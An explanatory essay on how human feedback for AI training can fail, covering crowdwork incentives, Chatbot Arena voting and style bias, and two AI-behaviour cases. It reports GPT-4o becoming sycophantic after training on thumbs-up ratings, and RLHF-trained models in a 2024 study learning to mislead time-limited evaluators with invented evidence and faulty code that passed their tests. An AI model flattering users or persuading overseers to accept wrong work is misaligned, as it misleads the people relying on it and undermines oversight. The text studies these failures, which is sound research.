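The best evidence on bonuses comes from tasks with right answers. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, randomly assigned Mechanical Turk workers to different pay schemes on four tasks. The base fee was $0.50, and in the main comparisons workers earned another $1 for good work.

| Task | Effect of the bonus | Did slower workers do better? |
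|---|---|---|
| Finding 20 typos in an article | 1.3 more typos found | Yes |
| Spotting differences between images | More pairs judged correctly | Yes |
| Transcribing handwriting | No significant effect | No |
| Transcribing accented speech | No significant effect | No |

The handwriting was easy, and workers without a bonus already got 95.2% of the words right, which left little room for improvement. Accuracy on the speech was only 75.4% without a bonus, but workers probably couldn't make out the remaining words however hard they listened. Ho and colleagues conclude that a bonus helps when extra effort can improve the work, which agrees with Camerer and Hogarth's review of laboratory experiments.

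Extra effort helps with some preference labelling tasks more than others. Checking an answer's facts against a source resembles proofreading, so a bonus should help. Judging a legal argument without legal training is more like transcribing an unfamiliar accent, so a bonus is less likely to help. Ho and colleagues suggest running a small pilot at a fixed fee to see whether people who take longer do better. For preference labels, that would require golden questions, since there is no other measure of quality.

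The size of the bonus and the target for earning it mattered too. In the proofreading task, offering $0.05 had little or no effect. Asking workers to find 75% of the typos that others found improved their work, but asking for 100% did not, perhaps because some gave up. An unconditional extra dollar worked about as well as the bonus but cost $1.50 per worker instead of $0.97.

In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) asked 307 people on Prolific to label 100 photographs of building entrances as accessible or inaccessible to wheelchair users. Half of the conditions offered £3 on top of a £4.50 fee if 8 of 10 randomly chosen labels were right, the same rule as in the example above. People offered the bonus spent 27% longer on each image but were only slightly more accurate than the others (80.1% compared with 78.2%).

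The pass mark may explain this small gain. Someone with 78.2% accuracy already has a 62% chance of getting at least 8 out of 10, and at 80.1% the chance is 68%. The extra effort therefore raised an average annotator's expected earnings by about 17 pence, while the bonus raised the employer's expected cost per annotator by about 45%.

Clearer instructions improved accuracy much more than the bonus did. Annotators who received specific rules, such as a maximum height for a doorstep, were right 85.6% of the time, compared with 74.9% for those told only that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. The bonus had a significant effect only among people with the specific rules, since it gave the others no information about what the employer meant by "accessible."

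Very large rewards can also make people spend longer on a task without making them more accurate. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Biases*, raised the stakes in reasoning tasks by a factor of 100, to more than a month's income. The participants, 1,236 college students in Nairobi, took 40% longer to respond, but their performance improved very little or not at all. On tasks like these, which were chosen because they invite intuitive mistakes, people can think for longer and still rely on the wrong cue.

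### Minimum times and rejected work

A minimum time is even less likely to help, because workers can meet it by waiting. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 41.5% of Mechanical Turk workers said they spend the extra minutes on other things. The paper quotes a worker on Reddit who read a warning against rushing, then made lunch and checked text messages before submitting. In the same survey, 22.4% said that a requester (the person who posts the task) had unfairly rejected their work for being too fast. These are self-reports from US workers, and the researchers discarded 59 of 207 responses as spam or incomplete. They advise against filtering by time except when an answer arrives impossibly fast.

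The threat of rejection seems to increase effort. On Mechanical Turk, a requester who rejects work doesn't pay for it, and the rejection lowers the worker's approval rating, which other requesters use to screen applicants. Ho and colleagues told some proofreaders that finding a single typo would guarantee the base fee. When no bonus was offered, these workers found 1.5 fewer typos than workers without the guarantee. This suggests that a "fixed" fee already works partly as a reward for quality, because workers guess how good their work must be to be accepted.

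The threat of rejection can also discourage people from taking a task. In the survey, 36.2% of workers said a requester's record of approving work affects whether they start a task, and 40.1% said it affects how hard they try. Some doubted they would receive a promised bonus. Careful people often disagree about preferences, so a requester who rejects labels that differ from an expert's will probably reject some honest ones. Withholding a bonus or future work because of a poor score is safer than refusing to pay for completed work.

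### Honest minority judgements

Any payment for agreement can discourage honest disagreement. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer answer A, and the company pays a bonus to anyone who matches a randomly chosen colleague. An annotator who prefers B has a 30% chance of earning the bonus by answering honestly and a 70% chance by choosing A. If everyone learns this, the labels become unanimous and the company never discovers that 30% of annotators preferred B. Paying for agreement with an expert has the same effect, except that the labels reflect the expert's taste instead of the majority's.

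Selecting annotators for their agreement with researchers is sensible if the developer wants the model to follow the researchers' preferences, but not if it wants to know what the public prefers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) cites OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which selected contractors this way, with a soft cut-off at 75% agreement. OpenAI stated openly that it was aligning the model to its researchers' preferences. The cut-off was demanding, given that researchers on OpenAI's earlier summarisation project agreed with one another only 73% of the time, though the tasks differed.

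A company can respond by basing pay only on golden questions that nearly everyone answers alike, leaving annotators free to disagree on the rest. This protects most dissent if annotators can't tell which questions affect their pay, but the same uncertainty may lead someone with unusual views to give the answer they expect from the majority on every question. The company also has to check that people of different backgrounds are certain of the golden answers, and not rely only on the certainty of a reward model trained on the majority's labels.

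Self-consistency checks compare annotators only with themselves, but they can still change whose views count. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for some prompts.

A more ambitious approach is peer prediction, which pays people according to how their answers relate to other people's, using formulas designed to make honesty the best strategy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) includes it among the ways to pay for honest opinions when nobody can observe the truth. One version, Bayesian truth serum, asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer, then rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. If 30% choose B over A when the average prediction was 20%, B earns ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.41 points and A earns ln(0.7/0.8) = −0.13, so the minority answer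 pays better.

In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) designed a payment scheme for comparisons such as preference labels. It assumes that if A is better than B, A should also beat a third answer C more often than B does. An annotator who prefers A to B can then expect other people's comparisons with C to support that choice, and the scheme uses bonuses and penalties to reward labels that fit this pattern. If everyone else is honest, honesty is each annotator's best strategy, and no other strategy that everyone shares pays better.

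This protects annotators whose own opinion is their best clue to what others think, but those who already know their taste is unusual may still earn more by imitating the majority.

Peer prediction also has a mixed record with real workers. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a 2014 experiment on Mechanical Turk in which people played a simple peer-prediction game repeatedly. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid more than the truth, and people given no incentive were more honest. Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011) summarises another experiment, in which Bayesian truth serum raised accuracy by almost 0.5 correct answers, from 2.08 in the control group. Punishing workers who disagreed with others helped about as much. Because these questions had correct answers, the result shows that both schemes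 can increase effort, but not that either protects workers who honestly hold a minority view.

Peer prediction is also hard to combine with an ordinary bonus. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that these mechanisms usually guarantee only that honesty gives the best average score. Someone who needs to clear a pass mark may have a better chance with a dishonest strategy that has a lower average. The paper therefore requires that honesty give at least as good a chance as any other strategy of exceeding any given score. It finds that no existing mechanism naturally meets this standard without strong assumptions, and it introduces one that does when there are two possible answers, as in most preference labelling.

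All these schemes need paid annotators whom the company can identify and check repeatedly. For anonymous chatbot users, *Users as Annotators* proposes generating the two answers with different models, one known to be better, and giving more weight to users who tend to prefer the better model's answers. Users are not paid, so they gain nothing by hiding their opinions, but the method still gives less weight to anyone who honestly prefers the weaker model's style.

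## Public votes and user ratings of chatbots

One of the most widely cited rankings of language models comes from the votes of anonymous volunteers, who have no bonus to lose and no employer checking their work. The ranking began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the research group LMSYS, and was later renamed LMArena and then Arena. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, counted about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people by January 2024. Arena now reports more than 82 million votes and over 10 million monthly users.

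### How votes become a ranking

A visitor types any question and sees answers from two models. The visitor can keep chatting, or vote for the left answer, the right answer, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so their reputations can't influence it.

The site then fits the Bradley–Terry model to the votes. A reward model gives each answer a score, whereas here each language model gets a single score for all its answers. On the Elo scale, borrowed from chess, the predicted chance that model A beats model B is:

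P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(s_A − s_B)/400))

A model that leads another by 100 points should beat it 64% of the time, and one that leads by 400 points should win 91% of the time. The site shows some pairs of models more often than others and reweights the votes to correct for this.

Each score has a confidence interval, so the order of neighbouring models is often uncertain. Arena now publishes a "rank spread" beside each model's rank. If three models have intervals entirely above a given model's interval and five others have intervals that overlap it, that model's spread is 4th to 9th.

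Voters are unpaid and face no penalty for a wrong vote. But unlike paid annotators, who usually judge answers to a stranger's question, voters judge answers to their own, so they know what they wanted and may plan to use the result. However, people often ask a question because they don't know the answer, which can make the responses hard to judge. A voter can easily compare two birthday poems but would have to look up a drug interaction to judge two answers about it.

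In the early data, answers averaged 269 tokens, so a voter could read both in under two minutes. Checking them takes longer.

### Voters compared with fact-checkers

To test the votes, Chiang and colleagues randomly selected 160 battles (the site's word for comparisons) between GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker Llama-2-13B, and a similar sample between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Berkeley graduate students, whom the paper calls experts, judged the same answers without knowing which model wrote them. They were told to check facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

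| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Voters agree with each expert | Experts agree with each other | GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, voters | GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, each expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 72.8%, 77.8% | 89.8% | 81.2% | 89.4%, 86.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8%, 83.1% | 79.4% | 76.3% | 82.5%, 89.4% |

Chiang and colleagues report that agreement between voters and experts is 5 to 10 points lower than agreement between experts, and attribute the gap mostly to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. But the gap differs greatly between the two samples, averaging over 14 points for Llama-2-13B and about one point for GPT-3.5-Turbo. In the GPT-3.5-Turbo sample, voters agreed with the second expert more often than the first expert did.

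The win rates are more consistent, since both experts favoured GPT-4-Turbo more strongly than voters did in both samples. If attentive voters would have chosen it as often as the experts did on average, random guesses would have to make up about 18% of the votes in its matchups with Llama-2-13B and 27% in those with GPT-3.5-Turbo to explain the difference. Random guesses compress the scores without changing the order of the models. But the experts checked facts, and some voters may have cared more about something else, which could also explain the difference.

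Chiang and colleagues also tried to detect people who vote without judging, by comparing each person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. They tested the method on 25 users whose messages were repetitive or meaningless, such as "hi" a hundred times, and 25 normal users. At the stricter setting, it caught 13 of the 25 abnormal users, a true positive rate of 52%, and wrongly flagged one normal user. The paper reports a true positive rate of 90%, but that figure is closer to the share of flagged users who were abnormal (13 of 14). A voter who always picks the longer answer would probably be even harder to detect, because many other votes also favor longer answers.

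### Length and formatting

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) began with a puzzle. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked level with or above Claude models that many people considered better. LMSYS suspected that voters were rewarding long answers with plenty of formatting, and added these features to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that A beats B = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Each β is a model's strength, and each z measures how far the two answers differ in length, headers, lists or bold text. The length measure starts from (length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B), so a 20-token gap counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The regression estimates the β values together with the γ values, which describe how strongly votes follow each feature. Ranking models by β alone is called style control.

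Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the units are standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally strong model's wins about 56% of the time. That advantage is equivalent to 43 Elo points, enough to move a model several places in the rankings.

| Model | Original rank | Controlling length | Controlling formatting | Controlling both |
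|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Controlling for formatting moved Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o-mini more on the leaderboard than controlling for length did, even though length has the larger coefficient. One reason is that long answers tend to contain more lists. When LMSYS controlled only for formatting, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, so the higher figure partly reflected the effect of length.

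LMSYS acknowledges that this analysis is observational. A step-by-step explanation makes an answer longer and may also make it better, in which case style control removes some real quality. Style control also can't adjust for features of style that it doesn't measure. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to count emojis and classify the tone of each answer, from very negative to very positive.

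Style control cannot separate careless votes from informed ones. Suppose one person asks for a comparison of three phones and picks the answer with a clear list because it is easier to use. Another asks a medical question and picks the longer answer because it looks thorough, using length as a shortcut for judging quality. Only the first person has a good reason for the preference, but both votes raise the style coefficients, so style control discounts both.

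Showing people the same content with randomly varied formatting would measure how much formatting matters, but not why. Researchers could investigate the reason by pointing out the factual errors in each answer and asking voters to choose again. Voters who switch had missed the errors or hadn't looked for them, while those who still prefer the friendlier answer have made an informed choice.

### Meta's Llama 4 Maverick

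A developer who knows what voters like can train a model to provide it. When Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it reported a score of 1417 on LMArena, which it said came from an "experimental chat version". According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), this version ranked second, or fifth with style control. The standard version that Meta had released to the public ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it a few days later.

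LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. Its answers were consistently longer and more formatted than its rivals', with frequent emojis. In Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark*, the reporter read the battles and was baffled that voters kept choosing wordy, often incorrect answers. This is one reader's impression, but it resembles the finding that paid annotators missed most of the errors in assertive answers. Training on quick approval can make answers more popular without making them more correct.

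heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions, and that Meta had labelled its version "Experimental". In a statement that the software developer Willison (2025) reproduced on a blog, LMArena said Meta should have made clear that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also added the public version to the ranking and updated its policies.

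Style control moved the experimental version down only three places, while the public version ranked 30 places lower. The experimental version may have had other appealing qualities that the controls did not measure, such as enthusiasm, or it may have been better at conversation. The Decoder notes that score differences between models are often marginal, so 30 places can be a smaller gap than it seems. Even if every voter made an informed choice, they gave second place to a model that people could not download.

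*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticises private testing on Chatbot Arena, which lets a developer try several variants and publish only the best score, so developers can benefit from luck. After 1,000 votes against equal opponents, a score has a standard error of about 11 Elo points. If a developer tests ten equally good variants, each with 1,000 votes, the highest score will on average be about 17 points too high.

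Arena's current rules address part of this problem. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires developers who want an early public listing to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release. Developers may still test several variants anonymously. If they release one, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after the release. These new votes correct a score that was high by luck, but a variant that appeals to voters' shortcuts will keep its advantage.

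Arena also gives developers conversation data from these private tests, which they can use to improve their models. It earns money by selling evaluations to AI labs and other businesses.

### Thumbs-up ratings and flattery in GPT-4o

Users' approval can also enter training directly. In the same month as the Llama 4 dispute, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, excessively flattering. OpenAI later wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

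OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.5 lower than a plain one on the main signal and 1 higher on user approval. If approval has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer's overall advantage is:

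w − 0.5(1 − w) = 1.5w − 0.5

Training favours the plain answer until w passes one third, then favours flattery, even though neither signal has changed. These numbers are invented. OpenAI does not isolate how much the thumbs ratings contributed, and says that changes to memory and fresher data may also have contributed.

Before launch, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests. The company also ran A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare their responses with everyone else's, and these users seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who had talked with the model at length, said its behaviour felt slightly off. They were mostly concerned about tone and style and did not identify flattery as the problem. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for flattery. The company released the update because users had responded well, and later called the decision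 "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A person can read a flattering answer closely, enjoy it and sincerely click thumbs-up, so carelessness is a poor explanation for the users' approval. Each user mostly sees one conversation at a time, where praise may seem deserved, while a tester who tries many different requests can notice that the model praises everything. The testers also knew OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour, which discourage flattery, so they had relevant expertise as well as more time.

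People can also enjoy a response in the moment that they would not endorse later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the longer account, OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B test results are good.

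### Estimating how reliable a user is

Developers who want to learn from users' choices could try to identify the careless ones. A platform can't easily use golden questions here, because users write their own prompts. *Users as Annotators* instead looks at how often each person prefers a stronger model A to a weaker model B, and assumes that user j picks A with probability:

1/2 + η_j(μ − 1/2)

Here μ is how often fully attentive people would prefer A, and η_j is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. A user's choices alone are not enough to estimate both, so the researchers mostly assume that μ is known and the same for everyone. Developers could estimate μ by having engineers or language experts label a few tens of comparisons.

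The method needs many choices from each person. If μ is 0.74, a rule that accepts anyone who picks A at least 31 times out of 50 would accept about 98% of fully attentive users and 6% of guessers. With three choices, a fully attentive user has only a 41% chance of picking A every time, and a guesser has a 13% chance. Early Chatbot Arena voters averaged fewer than three votes each.

The researchers tested the idea on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each. A reward model made the attentive choices, and the inattentive ones were coin flips. They then trained a language model on the choices, with and without the 20% of users who seemed least attentive. In four experiments, filtering raised the trained model's win rate over the original by 1 to 6 percentage points. With two equally strong models, where μ is 0.5, filtering did not improve it.

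Real users may not behave like these simulated ones. If the stronger model also writes longer answers, someone who always picks the longer answer will look highly attentive. An attentive user can look careless if their questions are easy for both models. In Chiang and colleagues' data, an AI judge preferred GPT-4 to Llama-2-70B on 97% of prompts about programming games in Python but only 53% of those about films. If a developer assumed μ was 0.75, a careful user who asked only about films would appear to be attentive 13% of the time.

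*Users as Annotators* suggests grouping similar users or taking their prompts into account, which would help with easy questions but would not identify shortcuts. The method is most plausible as a way to remove heavy users who click at random. It would take a trial with real people to show whether it does more.

### Stricter voters and newer rankings

Attentive judges may also change their standards. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1% overall, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all 14 pairs that received many votes in both years.

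Yet the stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed flat in 2024, the year that accounts for 92% of these votes. If voters had started guessing more often, that share should have moved towards 50%. Voters seem to have demanded more of both answers without becoming worse at choosing between them.

The change also appeared within individual voters, at 1.90 points a month, so new voters cannot explain all of it. But the data identify voters by network address, which several people can share. Harder questions could also produce more "both are bad" votes. Controlling for language, difficulty and other recorded features barely changed the trend, although the data did not include the questions themselves.

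Chen and colleagues cannot tell whether voters raised their standards or looked more closely for faults. Either way, "both are bad" meant something different in 2024 than in 2023. A thumbs-down similarly judges a single answer, so an unchanged chatbot could get more thumbs-downs as users get used to better chatbots. Chen and colleagues suggest using unchanged pairs of models as a reference. When they subtracted the change on other models' pairs, the average monthly rise for a model fell from 1.40 points to 0.19.

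According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began converting 10% of ordinary single-model chats into battles in March 2026, and has counted the resulting votes since May. These battles tend to involve longer and harder prompts. But the users came to chat rather than to compare models, and their votes favoured the answer on the left.

A preference for the answer on the left is clearer evidence of low effort than a preference for length, because nobody has a good reason to choose an answer for its position. Arena now estimates the left answer's advantage and removes it, as it does with style. It also corrects for the advantage a model gets when another model from the same company wrote the earlier part of the chat. Neither correction can show which answer a careless voter would have chosen after reading both.

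Some of Arena's newer rankings rely less on votes. Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026 for models that carry out tasks, uses signs such as whether people download the resulting files, express disapproval or have to correct the model. These signs are better evidence of whether the work was useful, but someone can download a faulty file without checking it. In July Arena added AutoEvals, which ranks models using reward models based on millions of users' preferences, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*. This ranking needs no new votes, but it can reflect any shortcuts earlier voters took.

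## Checking answers and code under a time limit

Most Arena votes concern questions without an answer key, so nobody can count how often a popular answer is wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used tasks with answer keys in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models on rewards meant to imitate human approval, and counted how often people working under a time limit accepted wrong answers and faulty programs before and after the training.

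### Tasks, rewards and evaluators

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about stories and articles that average about 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues kept two options per question, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to pick one and argue for it. The programming problems came from APPS, a set of coding challenges averaging 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

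The team started from Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model, for reading and from DeepSeek-Coder 7B for programming. For reading, they tried two reward models, a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such questions and a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they replaced the reward model with a fixed rule that rewarded a program if it passed the problem's two easiest tests. They designed the rule to imitate evaluators in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the correlation between two evaluators (0.63). The correlation between true correctness and the evaluators' verdicts was only 0.49.

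The evaluators did not supply the models' training labels, so the experiment tests whether a model that learns to score well on an imperfect imitation of human judgement also passes checks by real people.

Wen and colleagues used 35 Upwork freelancers for the reading task, all native English speakers and mostly teachers, writers, editors or students. For the programming task, they used 10 engineering and computer science students who knew Python. They had hired 45 people for reading and 20 for programming, but after a ten-item trial they dropped those who blindly agreed with the model, wrote careless tests or seemed to be copying from ChatGPT. Evaluators had 3 minutes per reading question, with the passage available, and 10 minutes per program, which they could run on their own tests. They did not know whether an output came from the original model or the trained one.

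Evaluators earned $3 for a correct verdict on a reading task and $1.50 for a wrong one, so someone who used all three minutes each time and was always wrong would still earn $30 an hour. For a programming task, they earned between $1 and $9 per verdict, depending on whether it was right and how confident they were.

### Approval and correctness

For each task, the team sampled 250 questions and had people judge both models' outputs. Evaluators approved an output if they thought it was more likely right than wrong, and "unsure" counted as a rejection.

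| Task and reward | True correctness | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | little change | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | about 52% → 50% | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | about 35%, little change | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

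The last column covers only questions that both models got wrong. The approximate correctness levels come from a critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026), whose main findings appear below.

Approval can rise without any gain in correctness because it includes the evaluators' mistakes. As shares of all outputs:

approval = correctness − right outputs rejected + wrong outputs accepted

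error rate = right outputs rejected + wrong outputs accepted

If correctness stays the same, the increase in wrong outputs that evaluators accept is half the sum of the changes in approval and error rate. For programming, this increase is (14.3 + 14.4) / 2, or about 14 points. Nearly all the extra approval and error came from evaluators accepting more faulty programs. A developer who looked only at approval would have wrongly concluded that training had made one more program in seven correct.

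For the reading task, the same calculation gives an increase of 10.8 points with the task-specific reward and 8.4 points with the general one. Evaluators also rejected more correct answers with the task-specific reward, an increase of 4.8 points. If correctness actually changed by two points, each of these figures would shift by one point.

For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained models with true correctness as the reward and had people judge the answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and evaluators accepted far fewer wrong outputs than after training on the imitation rewards. This suggests that flaws in the imitation rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem.

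### Why wrong outputs became harder to catch

Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent, and the evidence looked relevant even when the model had invented it or quoted it selectively. A typical passage takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so an evaluator with three minutes could check only part of it.

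Faulty programs from the original model typically failed the first test an evaluator tried. After RLHF, some passed all of the three to five tests that the evaluator wrote. One passed four of the evaluator's tests but only 27% of the full set. The trained model's faulty programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on testing, which was the part of their checking that the reward was modelled on.

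Wen and colleagues also tried to detect faulty programs from the model's internal activity. A similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but here it did little better than chance.

### Whether evaluators stopped trying

Wen and colleagues found no drop in effort that would explain why evaluators made more mistakes after RLHF. On reading questions, people used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF. On programs, the average time rose from 540 to 558 seconds out of a possible 600, and evaluators wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, so a few gullible people do not explain the result either.

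The reading times are weak evidence of equal effort. Everyone reached the time limit, so the times cannot show whether people wanted longer to read the trained model's arguments. People can also do something else while the time passes, as many Mechanical Turk workers said they did to meet minimum times.

The pattern of mistakes is more informative, and it fits people who were trying and were misled. With the task-specific reward, evaluators had a 58.5% error rate, higher than the 50% expected from pure guessing on a two-option question, though with 250 questions the difference is not much larger than the margin of error. Lazily agreeing with the model would explain why people accepted more wrong outputs, but it would also make them reject fewer right ones. By the calculation above, rejections of right outputs rose in one setting and hardly changed in the other two.

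The evaluators' confidence is harder to interpret. After the model was trained with RLHF, more evaluators were fully confident in wrong answers to the reading questions, while for faulty programs the increase was mainly in verdicts given with 75% confidence. But the programming fees rewarded overconfidence. Someone with an even chance of being right would earn $5 on average by claiming full confidence, $3 by claiming 75% and $2 by choosing "unsure". Wen and colleagues warn against treating these ratings as true probabilities.

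### How much more time might have helped

The study used one time limit per task and did not compare evaluators of different ability, so it cannot show how many mistakes more time or expertise would have prevented. Its limits were not unusually strict, as Wen and colleagues note that developers often rely on feedback from anonymous users who spend about a minute.

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) gives some idea of how time affects accuracy. Five Mechanical Turk workers had 40 seconds to search each passage and 5 more seconds to answer, while other workers read the whole passage with no time limit. Both groups earned bonuses for accuracy. On 49.9% of the questions in the final dataset, most of the hurried workers answered incorrectly. Three new readers then answered a sample of questions from the whole dataset with no time limit. Their majority answer was right 93.5% of the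 time, and 89.1% of the time on the sampled questions that most hurried workers had missed.

This comparison overstates the effect of time. Question writers earned bonuses for questions that hurried readers missed but unhurried readers got right, and the team discarded questions that most unhurried readers found unclear. The readers also had no model arguing for a wrong answer. The result shows that people can find the answers if they read the passages, but not that they would do so after seeing a persuasive argument.

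A model's work can also become harder to check when the model isn't rewarded for persuading people. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave contractors 45 seconds to judge an AI's solution to a grade-school maths problem. When OpenAI trained the model only to reach correct answers, its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. Contractors judged them less accurately and more slowly, especially on problems the model could not reliably solve. This qualifies the comparison in Wen and colleagues' study, because rewarding correctness removes the incentive to persuade the judge but gives the model no reason to make its work easy to check.

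Kirchner and colleagues then added a smaller model, the verifier, which learned to predict whether solutions were correct. The larger model earned rewards in a "helpful" role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in a "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that convinced it. After each round, the team trained a new verifier on both kinds of solution. By the end, contractors judged the helpful solutions as accurately as they had judged the original model's, and the model solved more problems than it had at the start. Contractors became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions, but that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

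The helpful model still solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution to make it easier to check. It reports that this avoids the tax, but its mathematical guarantee concerns a less capable verifier and does not describe how a person behaves under a 45-second limit.

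### Problems in the training setup

The most serious objection to Wen and colleagues' study concerns how they trained the reading model. Chandna and colleagues examined the code and found that training cut every story to about 480 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. In roughly 87% of cases, GPT-4o judged that the shortened story did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the story.

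A model in this position usually cannot work out the right answer, and the reward model cannot detect whether it has, so the model can raise its reward only by making its argument sound better. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time and argued for it.

They then repeated the training with the general reward, but let both the answering model and the reward model see the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. When they kept the new model and prompts but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story explains most of the improvement. Accuracy with the cut stories still did not fall as the reward rose, which suggests that the original result also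 depended on the older model or its prompts.

Wen and colleagues told the critics that the reward models' flaws were intentional, because real evaluators also work with limited information. This is a reasonable defence of the reward model, since a hurried judge may never read the relevant passage. It is much less convincing for the answering model, because a developer with hurried judges has no reason to hide most of the story from the model that must answer questions about it. Their paper also presents the training as a standard pipeline and, according to Chandna and colleagues, never mentions these restrictions.

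The programming experiment had a milder version of the problem. Training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain this model to test how much the limits mattered.

The model reached 72% accuracy, so RLHF can make a model more correct when it has the information it needs. But they did not repeat the human evaluation either, so nobody knows how convincing the 28% of answers that were wrong were to people. If evaluators accepted 70% of them, the rate at which they accepted wrong answers in the original study, about 20% of all answers would be wrong but accepted. At 50% accuracy, the figure would be 35%. Better training could therefore prevent many mistakes even if people remained equally easy to mislead.

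The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF led people to accept more wrong outputs, but not the finding that they did so with these particular models. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback can create incentives to mislead people, and that this has happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback. They doubt that this study shows how often it happens when developers train on labels from paid annotators.

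### Experiments that vary the time

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 485 people seven short puzzles with tempting wrong answers and randomly assigned them to a 30-second limit per puzzle or no limit. On most puzzles, people could consult GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give correct answers on some and confident wrong answers on others.

| | No limit | 30 seconds |
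|---|---|---|
| Right answers without AI | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 74.6% | 72.3% |

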